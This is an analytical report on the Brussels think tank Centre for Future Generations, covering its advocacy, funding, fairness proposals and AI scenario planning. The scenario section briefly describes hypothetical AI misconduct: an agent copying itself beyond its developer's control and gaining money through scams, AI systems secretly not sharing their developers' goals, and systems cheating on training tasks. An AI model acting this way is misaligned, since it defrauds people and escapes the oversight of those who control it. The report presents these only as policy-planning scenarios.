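# Centre for Future Generations: how it expects to influence EU technology policy

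## What CFG is and how it expects research to change policy

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a Brussels nonprofit that advises policymakers, mainly in the European Union, on technologies that change faster than the law does. It calls itself a "think-and-do tank" because its staff both publish research and press officials to adopt particular policies. According to *Our mission*, a short history on CFG's website, the tech entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and the social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot conceived it in 2021. It hired its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam in 2022, then set up its Brussels headquarters in 2023. It was called the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) until late 2024. *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world* says the name was changed for simplicity, because a four-letter initialism is hard to remember.

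CFG operates through two legal bodies, a Dutch foundation with charitable status and a Belgian association. The foundation passes money to the association, which employs staff in Brussels. Schuurman chairs the foundation's board, and de Groot also sits on it. Thomas Lingard, formerly global head of sustainability at Unilever, became chief executive in March 2025, and CFG had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

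CFG works on advanced AI (its name for the most capable general-purpose systems), biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Neurotechnology covers devices that connect with the brain, from implants to headbands and other wearables. The climate programme deals mostly with solar radiation modification, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Advanced AI became the most prominent programme, and in 2026 CFG spun it out into a separate foundation, Arq.

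In an August 2026 overview of its work, the Centre for Future Generations gave three criteria for choosing these fields: they can have an "asymmetric impact" worldwide, they are developing at an accelerating rate, and they lack clear governance frameworks. The fields do not all fit these criteria equally well. CFG itself describes solar radiation modification as still only theoretical, which is hard to reconcile with accelerating development, and the EU already has a governance framework for AI in the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The criteria have no thresholds or scores, so they do not explain why quantum technology, a fifth programme in 2023, later left the list.

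### Anticipate, inform, influence

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how it expects its activities to produce the results it wants. CFG's current version has three steps, which it calls anticipate, inform and influence. Its work on the European Biotech Act, a proposed EU law to help biotechnology companies grow, includes all three. CFG wanted the law to also cover biosecurity, meaning protection against the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents.

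CFG's researchers try to anticipate developments by applying foresight, the structured study of several possible futures, to what they learn from scientists and other experts. They produce scenarios and maps of emerging technologies for officials who have not yet begun drafting a law. One map, the Emerging Biotech Atlas, sorts new techniques by what people can do with them, such as read, write or edit biological material.

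The biosecurity issue was DNA made to order. Companies synthesise DNA from sequences that customers send them, and a customer could in principle order pieces of a dangerous pathogen. *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote with the Pandemic Action Network, RAND Europe, IBBIS and Pour Demain, pointed out that the EU had no law governing how orders are screened for such sequences. Suppliers regulated themselves, and not all of them belonged to the industry consortium that sets voluntary standards.

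This step fails if the researchers pick the wrong issue, or the right one years before any official has a reason to act on it. Both risks were low here because the World Health Organization had already singled out DNA synthesis as a gap in 2022, as the joint briefing acknowledges, and an EU law was on its way. The case is therefore better evidence that CFG can connect a known problem to a bill than that it can anticipate problems.

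CFG informs policymakers and their advisers by turning research into briefings, guides and events. On 9 April 2025, it co-hosted a roundtable with the news outlet Euractiv on reconciling biosecurity with competitiveness, which PYMNTS's *Rewriting the Rulebook* (2025) also recorded. In September, it held an evening event on governing synthetic biology, with speakers from industry and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

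The weak point is that officials can understand a risk without acting on it. An official can leave a briefing well informed and still rank cheaper, faster approvals above security checks. In its annual report, CFG quotes a Commission policy officer who found the atlas clear and a Norwegian member of parliament who said they had never learned so much about a new topic in one meeting. CFG selected the quotations, which are about learning, and none of them describes a decision that changed as a result.

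To influence, CFG proposes solutions and advocates for them, through consultation responses and direct meetings with the Commission, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and national governments. On the Biotech Act it met the cabinet, or private office, of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis. It also filed the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act*, most of which concerns biomanufacturing. None of the three headline requests is primarily about biosecurity. A later section asks the EU to:

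- make early threat modelling and access controls a requirement in EU funding, licensing and certification;
- set up a coordination body linking the EU's cybersecurity, medicines and health-emergency authorities with the Commission's home affairs department;
- promote consistent worldwide standards for screening synthetic DNA.

The European Commission named new biosecurity risks in the proposal it published on 16 December 2025. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the text would require screening, record-keeping and reporting for a list of "biotechnology products of concern", which the Commission could update as the science develops. The duties would also apply to online marketplaces.

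CFG writes in its annual report that its advocacy "helped move biosecurity from a peripheral concern to a recognised priority" in the Act. The timing is consistent with this, but others were asking for similar things. Four organisations signed the joint briefing alongside CFG, and the industry association EuropaBio also asked for EU-level coordination on biosecurity and defence. CFG dates its formal submission to November 2025, only weeks before the proposal came out, when the drafting was probably well advanced. If CFG influenced the text, it more likely did so through the spring roundtable, the joint briefing or the cabinet meeting than through that submission. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that CFG was one of several advocates who got much of what they wanted on screening.

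Even that result is provisional, because the Biotech Act was still a proposal on 23 June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap* (2026). Parliament and the national governments can still weaken the screening duties, and any duties they pass will still have to be enforced.

### How the theory changed between 2023 and 2025

CFG has published two plans that explain how it expects to have an effect. The first, the International Center for Future Generations' *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), was updated in September 2023. The board approved its replacement, the Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), on 4 November 2025.

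The 2023 theory starts from the premise that legislation changes the behaviour of everyone in a society, so anyone who wants large-scale change has to work with lawmakers. CFG would connect scientists with policymakers from the top down, and civil society with policymakers from the bottom up. It expected the combination to start a "flywheel effect". Political support for long-term policy would grow as people came to see how present decisions affect later generations, and politicians' greater attention to the long term would then make more people familiar with the idea.

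That causal claim is testable in principle, for instance by tracking whether public concern about a technology rises before or after politicians take it up. CFG did not set out such a test, but it did define success. Its activities "must always aim for a real-world, observable change in policies", such as a new or amended law. It also counted a new public body, a government's changed position on a treaty, or a shift in what major foundations fund. A few lines later it softened this to a standard that almost any active think tank could meet: contributing to the understanding of an issue and, where necessary, taking part in a decision as one of many outside actors at a critical moment.

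The 2025 plan replaces the flywheel and the demand for observable policy change with the three steps and what CFG calls its impact framework. Under this framework, CFG selects projects by considering the full policy lifecycle from agenda-setting to implementation, the potential for disproportionate impact on neglected risks and opportunities, and the likelihood of shaping political priorities. These criteria help CFG decide whether to start a project, but they don't provide a way to find out afterwards whether it worked.

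Attention to the full lifecycle is still an improvement. An organisation that counts only new laws will tend to lose interest once a law passes, even though much of the law's effect depends on what regulators do next. The 2023 plan already listed enforcement of existing law among its objectives. CFG acted on this in 2025 by launching an Enforcement Initiative, which tracks how the EU's digital and data laws work in practice.

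Some of the bottom-up half also remains. CFG still says it builds "public and political support" for its proposals, and in 2025 it raised money for public outreach on climate interventions. But civil society no longer has a defined role in the mechanism, and the plan's language about existential risk is gone.

Both plans describe CFG as "solution agnostic", but by 2025 that description had become hard to defend. In the later plan, CFG also commits itself to a "limited but strategic set of EU policy interventions" and says that its AI work revolves around one of them, a jointly governed research institution called a CERN for AI. CFG's researchers may have reached this preference honestly, but once CFG campaigns for it, officials have reason to keep it in mind when reading their analysis of the alternatives.

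For 2025, CFG reports 97 media mentions in ten countries, 1,290 registered event guests and a 951% rise in website traffic. These numbers measure reach, which belongs to the inform step. For the influence step, CFG offers narrative claims like the one about biosecurity, without explaining how it separated its own contribution from those of others.

### Why CFG works through the EU

In its annual report, CFG calls the EU "the best available lever" for overseeing emerging technologies, though not the only one, citing the EU's role as a legislator on global issues and the size of its market. CFG makes a stronger claim in the 2025 plan: "By influencing EU policy, we shape international governance."

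The Brussels Effect could make this true. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. Governments elsewhere may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply. Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who coined the term and spoke at CFG's conference in October 2025, sets five conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must target something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to keep separate standards for Europe and the rest of the world.

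CFG's programmes meet these conditions to very different degrees. Consumer neurotechnology fits best, since a company selling brain-sensing headbands worldwide has good reason to design a single product. DNA screening is a less certain fit because a supplier checks orders one at a time, so it could screen European orders strictly and others loosely, unless a single procedure were cheaper or its other customers asked for it.

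Solar radiation modification hardly fits this mechanism. A government could release reflective particles into the upper atmosphere without selling anything in Europe, so the EU could not directly restrain it by controlling access to the European market. A CERN for AI falls outside the mechanism because it would be an institution, not a rule that companies abroad would have to follow. It might still influence other countries through its research or by example, but that would need a separate argument.

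The EU may also lack the capacity and the appetite for strict rules. CFG set up its Enforcement Initiative because it sees a "digital enforcement gap", and companies have little reason to follow a rule in Asia or America if regulators seldom apply it in Europe. The European Commission (2026) describes the purpose of the Biotech Act as streamlining rules and procedures so that products reach patients sooner. The biosecurity duties are an exception in a bill that mostly reduces the burden on companies.

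CFG's more detailed work relies on negotiation as well as the market. In its Biotech Act submission, it asks the EU to develop shared principles with the OECD, the World Health Organization and the Australia Group, an export-control forum, and to spread them through trade and diplomatic channels. This approach is sensible, but it depends on other governments agreeing, so EU influence is much less automatic than the sentence in the plan implies. EU policy may shape international governance for some products under some conditions, and CFG would do better to specify those products and conditions.

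### Money and independence

CFG began with a pledge of €2 million a year for five years from the Dreamery Foundation, part of Schuurman's philanthropy, and seed money from a second foundation, Tanka. Spending soon exceeded the Dreamery pledge. The Dutch foundation spent €1.96 million in 2023 and €4.80 million in 2024, according to the accounts that the Centre for Future Generations (2024) published under Dutch charity rules. In 2025 CFG spent €7.28 million, more than half of it on staff, against income of €5.58 million.

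It covered the difference from reserves and calls this a planned use of them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Standard form publication requirement*, which gives the Dutch foundation's own slightly lower income figure of €5.42 million, reports a 2025 loss of €1,705,191 and a year-end continuity reserve of €464,976. At the 2025 rate of spending, that reserve would last only a little over three weeks. CFG says it aims to hold its present size in 2026 while it finds more donors.

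While searching for donors, CFG has loosened its rule about whose money it takes. In its 2023 plan, it said that, to keep its independence, it would "not accept corporate donations or apply for government grants". In its 2025 plan, it rules out only "primary funding" from governments or corporations, and mentions public institutions as a source of grants. CFG does not define "primary", but on a natural reading, a company or a ministry could now fund a substantial minority of its budget.

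In October 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *Funding principles* already listed one public funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA is sponsored by a British government department and pays for SAFEGEOGOV, a project in which CFG, the University of Leeds and the OECD build scenarios for governing solar radiation modification. CFG's August 2026 overview still described its funding as "entirely philanthropic", which is wrong if that description covers ARIA's money. CFG does disclose the grant, and taking it does not make the research unsound.

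CFG refuses money from political parties, but its founding donor, Dreamery, has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, Germany and at the European level. CFG also discloses this, and its *Funding principles* still included the statement in August 2026. The more practical concern is that the co-founder whose philanthropy supplied the seed money also chairs the board. CFG says it wants no donor to provide a majority of its income, but expects that to take time. Its annual report lists supporters without the amount each gave, so readers cannot tell from it how far CFG is from that goal.

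### What lobbying records can confirm

CFG is listed in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions, under number 286697151251-49. Registration shows that CFG has accepted the disclosure rules, but the log of meetings is better evidence of access. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have had to publish those meetings with minutes, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), written for the campaign group Transparency International EU. So far, the only evidence that CFG met the Dombrovskis cabinet is CFG's own account, which can be checked against a published log. CFG's annual report does not include a count of its meetings with officials.

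Such meetings are common but unevenly spread. Kergueno counted 27,523 between December 2024 and late April 2026. Just 500 organisations accounted for 47% of them, and only 16% involved NGOs. Regular access would set a group of CFG's size apart from most registered organisations, but a single meeting with a commissioner's staff would not.

The financial figures in the register are little help because companies report what they spend on lobbying, while non-commercial bodies report their entire budget. Transparency International EU warns in *Lobbyists*, its database built on the register, that comparing the two is misleading. MEPs must publish their meetings, but they often list an organisation under a name other than its registered one. CFG has changed its name once and still spells it "Center" in some of its legal papers, so a search of Parliament's records could easily miss some of its meetings.

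## What future generations mean in CFG's arguments

The future generations in CFG's name are people who have not been born. CFG appeals to their interests when it argues for anticipatory governance, which means preparing rules and institutions before a technology's effects are widespread. CFG's argument is that people who do not exist yet cannot vote or lobby, so politicians have little incentive to protect them. Later voters also cannot easily reverse some choices about technology. Present institutions therefore need a way to consider future people's interests before they decide.

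CFG's *Europe is finally thinking about the future*, a commentary on the EU's new fairness strategy, illustrates this with solar radiation modification, which would reflect sunlight away from Earth. CFG writes that the technique could affect weather, farming and ecosystems for centuries, and that the grandchildren who would live with the results have no say in whether it happens.

Adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere would be hard to reverse, even though they fall out within a year or two and a government could stop adding them. The particles only mask warming, while the greenhouse gases that cause it stay in the air. If emissions had continued in the meantime, a sudden stop would bring much of the masked warming back within a decade or two. A later generation could therefore inherit a programme that it had not chosen and could not safely end quickly.

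But nobody knows what that generation would want. People facing extreme heat might welcome the technology, or they might be glad that nobody had used it. CFG's *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* responds to this uncertainty by arguing that policies "should expand rather than narrow" the options open to them. CFG warns that without public research, later decision-makers would lack the knowledge to judge the technology, and that fragmented or private research could make unilateral experiments normal. It therefore wants public research funding to come before for-profit development, and European satellites to monitor for atmospheric tests.

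This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to research solar radiation modification. Research keeps the option of using it open, but may also make its use more likely, and using it would take away future generations' choice of whether to start. CFG does not say how to weigh these two effects.

### How the wording changed

CFG used the word "existential" four times in its 2023 plan, applying it to democratic processes as well as to humanity as a whole. An existential risk usually means only a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. CFG warned that there were "no quick wins in the area of catastrophic and existential risk" and called for a paradigm shift to revive long-term thinking. Its ultimate goal was to safeguard future generations and democratic processes.

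The word does not appear in the 2025 plan. CFG had once said that it might come across "existential risks" it was unaware of, but in the plan it wrote "risks of emerging technologies" instead. Its mission became helping policymakers anticipate and govern rapid technological change. CFG moved future generations to its list of values, where it says, under compassion, that it will "empathise with" their needs. CFG gives no reason in the plan for the new wording.

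CFG kept using the term elsewhere. The Commission accepted submissions on its fairness strategy between 14 October and 11 November 2025, around the time CFG's board approved the new plan. In its submission, CFG says its proposals address "long-term existential risks", and that its climate work with the OECD concerns threats to "the very existence of future generations". Even in the 2025 plan, CFG describes frontier AI research as "potentially dangerous". The change in the plan is therefore weak evidence that CFG became less worried about catastrophe.

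### What CFG asked the Commission for

CFG's first request was for mandatory intergenerational impact assessments of technology, climate and economic policy. Officials would have to estimate both the risks of acting and the benefits lost by not acting, for example when overly strict rules delay a treatment. They would do this throughout the policy cycle, in public and with outside participation.

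Counting both sides guards against a bias towards blocking things, but the result would depend heavily on how officials value distant effects. Economists usually discount future costs by a fixed percentage a year. At 3%, a €1 million harm a century from now counts as about €52,000 today, and at 1% as about €370,000. CFG specifies neither a discount rate nor a time horizon, so two officials could follow its proposal and reach opposite conclusions.

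CFG also wanted permanent citizens' assemblies that use foresight and regularly feed recommendations into policy decisions. It suggested exploring ways to represent non-human nature, including legal protections for rivers and ecosystems. It asked the Commission to keep spreading training for officials across all its departments in "futures literacy", the ability to reason about several possible futures. CFG added that training would not be enough and that the departments should also hire technologists.

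The most distinctive request was for differential technology development, which means choosing which technologies to speed up and which to hold back. CFG's aim is to have protective technologies arrive before the ones that could amplify risks or concentrate power. It sorts its examples as follows:

- **Speed up:** climate adaptation, defensive biosecurity and open AI safety research, which CFG says address existential challenges without concentrating power.
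- **Set up governance before widespread use:** consumer neurotechnology, which could irreversibly alter human capability, and solar radiation modification, which could have global consequences.
- **Build capability and safeguards together:** advanced AI and biotechnology.

CFG sorts technologies by how people would use them as much as by field. For example, it wants consumer brain devices to wait for rules, but wants Europe to prioritise clinical neurotechnology for unmet medical needs. Within biotechnology, it would speed up metagenomic early warning, which sequences all the genetic material in a sample such as sewage to spot new pathogens. Its priorities also include desalination, indoor food production, independent AI evaluation, and drones and counter-drone systems.

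Drones fit awkwardly with a principle about avoiding risk and concentrated power. CFG justifies them on grounds of collective security, which is a respectable reason but separate from that principle. Its biotechnology proposals raise a similar problem, because CFG wants "dual-use innovation pathways" that serve both civilian and military purposes. Accelerating only the defensive part becomes harder as civilian and military development grow closer.

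Holding a technology back also depends on what other countries do. CFG says in its commentary that the United States and China are racing ahead on AI and biotechnology. If Europe slowed down alone, it might change the order in which technologies reach Europeans without changing the order in which the world develops them.

### What the Commission adopted

The European Commission adopted its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* on 5 March 2026. The strategy has the broad aim of sharing benefits and responsibilities fairly across age groups while leaving good opportunities to people not yet born. Most of it concerns housing, work, education, care and climate, and at best it partly addresses CFG's main requests.

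| CFG's request | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| Mandatory intergenerational impact assessments | A continued "Youth Check" of how key initiatives affect young people, and support for an AI-enabled Futures Balance Tool |
| Permanent citizens' assemblies | Support for citizens' panels and participatory foresight, without a permanent body |
| Foresight training for EU officials | A multilingual policymaking package for national administrations |
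| Differential technology development | Support for "human-centred, ethical" innovation, without sorting technologies by risk |
| An EU digital enforcement agency | No equivalent |

The consultation record does not show whether CFG influenced even these partial matches. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the call for evidence drew 106 contributions, 46 of them from NGOs. Some contributors asked for intergenerational impact assessments, but the document does not mention CFG.

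The strategy is also non-binding. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) explains that a Commission communication creates no legal obligations, although such documents often lead to later legislation. CFG's commentary overstates the political achievement when it stresses how hard it is to get 27 countries to agree, because the Commission adopted the text on its own and only invited national governments to act on it.

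The Commission has since delivered one of its main promises, an Intergenerational Fairness Index, which its Joint Research Centre announced in *New JRC tool tracks European policies for the well-being of future generations* (2026). According to Giufrè's *The EU's new intergenerational fairness index* (2026), the index scores all 27 member states on six indicators. Four cover social and economic fairness for younger and older people, and the other two cover environmental fairness and societal resilience. Environmental fairness has improved in every member state since 2010, while resilience has declined since the pandemic. Comparable data on children's wellbeing, young people's mental health and long-term care are still scarce.

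None of the six indicators is specifically about governing technology. An index built on past trends would also be slow to show the dangers CFG emphasises, because a country's scores could look good until the year of an engineered pandemic. The scores also cannot measure EU policy as such, because national governments control pensions, education and much of social policy, as the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations had pointed out before the index existed.

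CFG welcomed the strategy but complained that it treats transformative technologies "almost entirely as economic opportunities rather than governance challenges". The complaint is mostly fair. The passage on AI, neurotechnology and quantum technology focuses on encouraging innovation, digital skills and access, and the strategy does not mention solar radiation modification, though it does cite the AI Act in a footnote and warn that changes in work could worsen inequality. CFG's own submission also relies on economic arguments, including the growth of the neurotechnology market and the high-value jobs Europe could lose by falling behind in biotechnology.

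CFG sees three ways to make up for the omission. First, the Commission will ask its ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics, for recommendations on "Fair Digital Futures, AI and Digital Public Goods". CFG hopes to use this to put forward proposals on biotechnology as well, although biotechnology fits that topic only loosely. Second, CFG wants the designers of the Futures Balance Tool to include plausible but overlooked developments, so that officials do not merely extend today's assumptions. Third, CFG and others can ask what the strategy has changed when the progress report is due in early 2028.

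Other groups were more concerned about the lack of binding commitments. The Good Lobby (2026), a nonprofit that trains citizens to lobby, found that the strategy offered familiar tools, no clear definition of intergenerational fairness and nothing enforceable. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations called the strategy a significant step forward but "institutionally cautious". The foundation regretted that the Commission had left out an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness, which a panel of 150 randomly selected citizens had proposed. The European Youth Forum was more positive in *New strategy to build a fairer future across generations* (2026), though its top demand is to make the Youth Check mandatory. AGE Platform Europe, which represents older people, objected that the strategy's response to age discrimination was weak, according to Agence Europe's *EU strategy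 for intergenerational equity* (2026).

Calls for something firmer have continued. In October 2026, the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and civil society, called for fairness to become a measurable principle in all EU policies, according to its *Measuring and embedding intergenerational fairness in EU policymaking* (2026). A week later, the Commission launched a pledge that asks signatories to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, with examples such as access to sports facilities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches new pledge to address intergenerational fairness, future inequality* (2026).

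CFG's main proposal could probably remain feasible even while the Commission is trying to cut red tape. The Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC) argues in its *Impact Assessment for Intergenerational Fairness* that the existing lawmaking rules would need only minor adjustments to include foresight and a check on long-term risks to fundamental rights. But the Commission is revising those rules, and JESC warns in its *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* that weaker impact assessments would undermine the strategy.

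### Would present-day interests justify the same policies?

Much of CFG's submission rests on benefits to people alive today. CFG argues for procurement reform by claiming that a 1% efficiency gain would save €20 billion a year. It wants permits for AI computing sites within 180 days to close a gap with competitors. Rules on brain data would protect people who wear the devices now, and screening DNA orders would protect anyone alive during an outbreak. In the 2025 plan, CFG justifies its biotechnology programme by Europe's "economic and geopolitical prospects" and does not mention later generations.

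Future generations matter more to the argument about solar radiation modification. People alive today have reason to fear a unilateral deployment, but the case for funding research now so that officials can make good decisions decades from now depends largely on the interests of people who will live then. Long-horizon impact assessments and formal representation for the unborn would also make little sense without concern for future generations.

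Appealing to future generations would be most informative where present and future people want different things, but CFG seldom chooses such cases. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations wanted more attention to public debt, which can let one generation spend money that another has to repay. CFG mostly proposes policies that it says would benefit both present and future people. Even where it identifies a possible conflict, it leaves the trade-off unresolved. It asks the EU to expand computing capacity rapidly, on sites with clean energy, but elsewhere in the same submission it warns about AI's growing use of energy, water and rare materials.

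A policy that helps both groups is easier to pass. Because of this overlap, appealing to "future generations" often adds moral weight to a recommendation that CFG could defend without it.

### Present harms and distant risks

Critics of long-term arguments worry that these arguments draw attention away from people who are suffering now. For example, a measure that cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation if one counted only the roughly 8 billion people alive, and about a million more if one also counted a trillion people who might live later. On that reasoning, a tiny and uncertain reduction in a distant risk could take priority over preventing almost any present harm, such as discrimination by hiring software. CFG does not make this calculation in either plan or in its submission.

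The dispute has already reached EU regulation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, describes a disagreement over which risks should come first as core parts of the AI Act near enforcement. It is between effective altruism, which he says stresses humanity's long-term wellbeing, and a tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights. He writes that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe is increasingly influential there. These claims concern Commission officials and are not evidence about CFG.

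A defender of long-term policy can reply that catastrophes also violate the rights of people alive when they happen, and that the same institutions often address both catastrophic risks and harms such as discrimination. A regulator with the power to inspect a company's AI system can check whether it discriminates and whether it helps people make weapons. CFG's submission fits this reply fairly well. It asks for stricter enforcement against platforms that harm young people's mental health and warns that brain data could enable surveillance by companies and governments.

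The reply is less convincing when money and staff are limited. An inspector who spends a month testing AI models for weapons knowledge cannot spend that month testing hiring software, even if the law covers both. CFG's summary lists thirteen recommendations without ranking them, though CFG later says that a credible fairness strategy "must begin with trustworthy AI". Its reasons include inequality, lost jobs and concentrated wealth as well as safety, so an inspector could not use even that priority to decide which test to run first.

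## How CFG builds scenarios and tests policies against them

CFG's main tool for setting priorities under uncertainty is the scenario, a detailed description of one possible future that planners use to test their policies. Scenarios are a method of foresight, as distinct from forecasting, in which people estimate how likely each outcome is. CFG's largest scenario project, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (July 2025), describes five ways AI could develop, mostly up to 2032, each with two alternative endings. In April 2026 CFG published twenty policies for Europe that it had tested against those scenarios.

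### From 25 factors to ten storylines

The Centre for Future Generations describes its method as a blend of expert consultation and morphological analysis. In morphological analysis, researchers list the main uncertain factors, combine their possible values and discard inconsistent combinations.

CFG says it began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, although its published tables list only 22. It kept nine that it judged to be fairly independent of each other. It dropped public backlash, for instance, because backlash matters mainly by making a slowdown or a treaty more likely, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It then turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no condition. Three of the definitions are:

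- Automated AI research: AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them that way.
- Powerful open-weight models: anyone can download the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.
- Multilateral AI safety agreement: at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts AI development above a set threshold.

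The other six are useful AI agents, guardrails against misuse, a narrow US lead over China, a single developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, an escalating US-China rivalry, and scalable alignment. Scalable alignment means a known method for making AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work accurately.

Yes-or-no conditions are easy to combine, but they lose information. A 50% speed-up in AI research counts as a "no", just as no speed-up would.

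Nine such conditions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and it printed four exclusions:

1. no automated research together with no scalable alignment;
2. a clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead and no multilateral agreement;
3. powerful open-weight models together with inadequate guardrails;
4. an escalating US-China rivalry without automated research.

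CFG does not say how many combinations remained after the exclusions. The count below is not CFG's, and it assumes each exclusion rules out only the pair or triple printed.

| Factors | Combinations | Ruled out | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Open-weight models, guardrails | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Front-runner, US lead, agreement | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Automated research, alignment, rivalry | 8 | 3 | 5 |

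None of the exclusions links factors in different rows, so the number of combinations is 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210. CFG's team then used its judgement to reduce these to about ten storylines, grouping similar combinations and choosing the "must-have" ones. CFG writes that it had no fixed number in mind, but also that it aimed for a maximum of ten.

Two of the exclusions don't match what CFG seems to have intended. CFG says the third leaves out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers, but the printed version removes the opposite cases, where guardrails fail. Read literally, the first exclusion would remove CFG's own slow-progress scenario, in which nobody has automated AI research or stopped AI systems from cheating on their training tasks. CFG probably meant that alignment matters less when progress is slow. Neither correction changes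 the total of 210.

CFG also defines a narrow US lead in two conflicting ways. In its table, the term means the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, but in its explanation of the second exclusion, it means the US is at least a year ahead. Only the table's definition justifies the exclusion, since an American company a year ahead of everyone would also put the US a year ahead of China.

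These slips matter less than they would in a mathematical model, because CFG kept changing the storylines afterwards. From September 2024 it showed drafts to experts from academia, civil society and government, excluding people with direct industry ties. It reports 20 participants but names 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. The two unnamed participants may be from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, because CFG thanks it for contributing several experts but lists nobody with that affiliation.

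CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. During the consultation, reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, so CFG wrote both endings.

### The five scenarios

CFG's published version, *The future of AI*, organises the scenarios only by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control it. The companies in the stories are fictional.

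- **Plateau:** Progress stalls for lack of good training data, and AI settles into useful but narrow jobs. Either cheap AI spreads peacefully, or people strip the safeguards from a downloadable model and cyberattacks multiply.
- **Big AI:** A few American companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight. Europe either develops a competitive alternative or loses access to American services in a dispute over regulation.
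- **Arms Race:** The US and China run secret, state-backed AI projects, and China steals American models. A crisis over Taiwan in 2028 ends in war or in an uneasy balance between three blocs, one of them European.
- **Diplomacy:** In late 2027 an AI agent copies itself beyond its developer's control and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft. The shock brings governments together, and they reach either a global licensing system or a fragile pause that great-power competition wears down.
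- **Takeoff:** AI systems take over AI research and are running entire organisations by 2030. People then either live in abundance with little control over events, or discover that most of the systems never shared their goals.

### Testing policies against the scenarios

A policy option is robust if it performs acceptably in every scenario considered, not only the most likely one. To find such options, CFG compiled more than forty candidates, mainly from its scenario work and a joint report with RAND Europe and several universities. According to the annex of CFG's *AI Preparedness*, seven members of CFG's team then evaluated them independently. They scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability (how feasible it is in current politics) and implementation difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. After they had also recorded their confidence in each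 option and picked their personal top tens, CFG kept twenty options.

The annex does not name the seven. Independent scoring stops colleagues from copying each other but does not remove their shared assumptions. CFG was already campaigning for one of the twenty winners, a CERN for AI, so outside evaluators would have made the exercise more convincing.

For example, CFG tests a unified EU capital market, in which the EU would harmonise insolvency law, financial supervision and market rules so that investors could fund AI companies across borders more easily. In the table below, the second column summarises CFG's verdicts, and the third adds complications from CFG's stories that it does not discuss in those verdicts.

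| Scenario | CFG's verdict | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable for funding the use of AI, but less urgent | Investors have lost their enthusiasm for AI |
| Big AI | Critical, because concentrated capital decides who can compete | In one ending, the US threatens chip controls that money alone cannot overcome |
| Arms Race | Critical, for the same reason | European governments have turned to defence and reindustrialisation |
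| Diplomacy | Important, because it gives Europe capabilities to bring to negotiations | The US and China make the first binding deal between themselves |
| Takeoff | Essential for raising money quickly | Leading companies have almost fully automated their research by summer 2028 |

CFG gives this reform its highest ratings for urgency and difficulty and its lowest for tractability. That combination is most damaging in the Takeoff scenario, where CFG warns that Europe must have its capabilities in place beforehand. A reform completed in 2032 would be too late. Because CFG scores feasibility separately from robustness, it can call an option robust in a scenario even when the option would probably not be ready in time.

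CFG also applies a looser standard than it claims. It says that all twenty options perform well in all five scenarios, but its formal criterion requires value only in "multiple AI futures". For example, it kept a plan to make European industries essential partners for AI companies, even though it rated the plan "less relevant in Takeoff".

The approach favours general reforms. A better capital market would help Europe even without AI, so it looks robust almost automatically. An emergency plan for an AI system that escapes control might be useless in four scenarios but essential in the fifth. CFG says it gave such scenario-specific measures lower priority, so a government using the list would still need separate contingency plans.

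It would also need to decide where to start, but CFG's summary and conclusion differ on which options are very urgent. Each lists six, and only four appear in both. The summary includes hiring AI experts and making models harder to misuse. The conclusion replaces these with simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over semiconductors.

### Why CFG gives no probabilities

CFG considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted officials to think through each future and the decisions that could lead there rather than focus on whichever looked most probable. The concern is reasonable, since an official who hears that one scenario has a 50% chance may stop reading the others.

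However, CFG does not keep to this restraint. One of its key takeaways is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which is a claim about probability. It promoted the project under the title *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The scenarios cannot support that conclusion, because CFG chose them partly for their relevance to policymakers. It could have left out a quiet future as uninteresting, even if that future was likely. CFG has evidence separate from the scenarios that today's AI will be disruptive, including employers' policies of using AI before hiring people.

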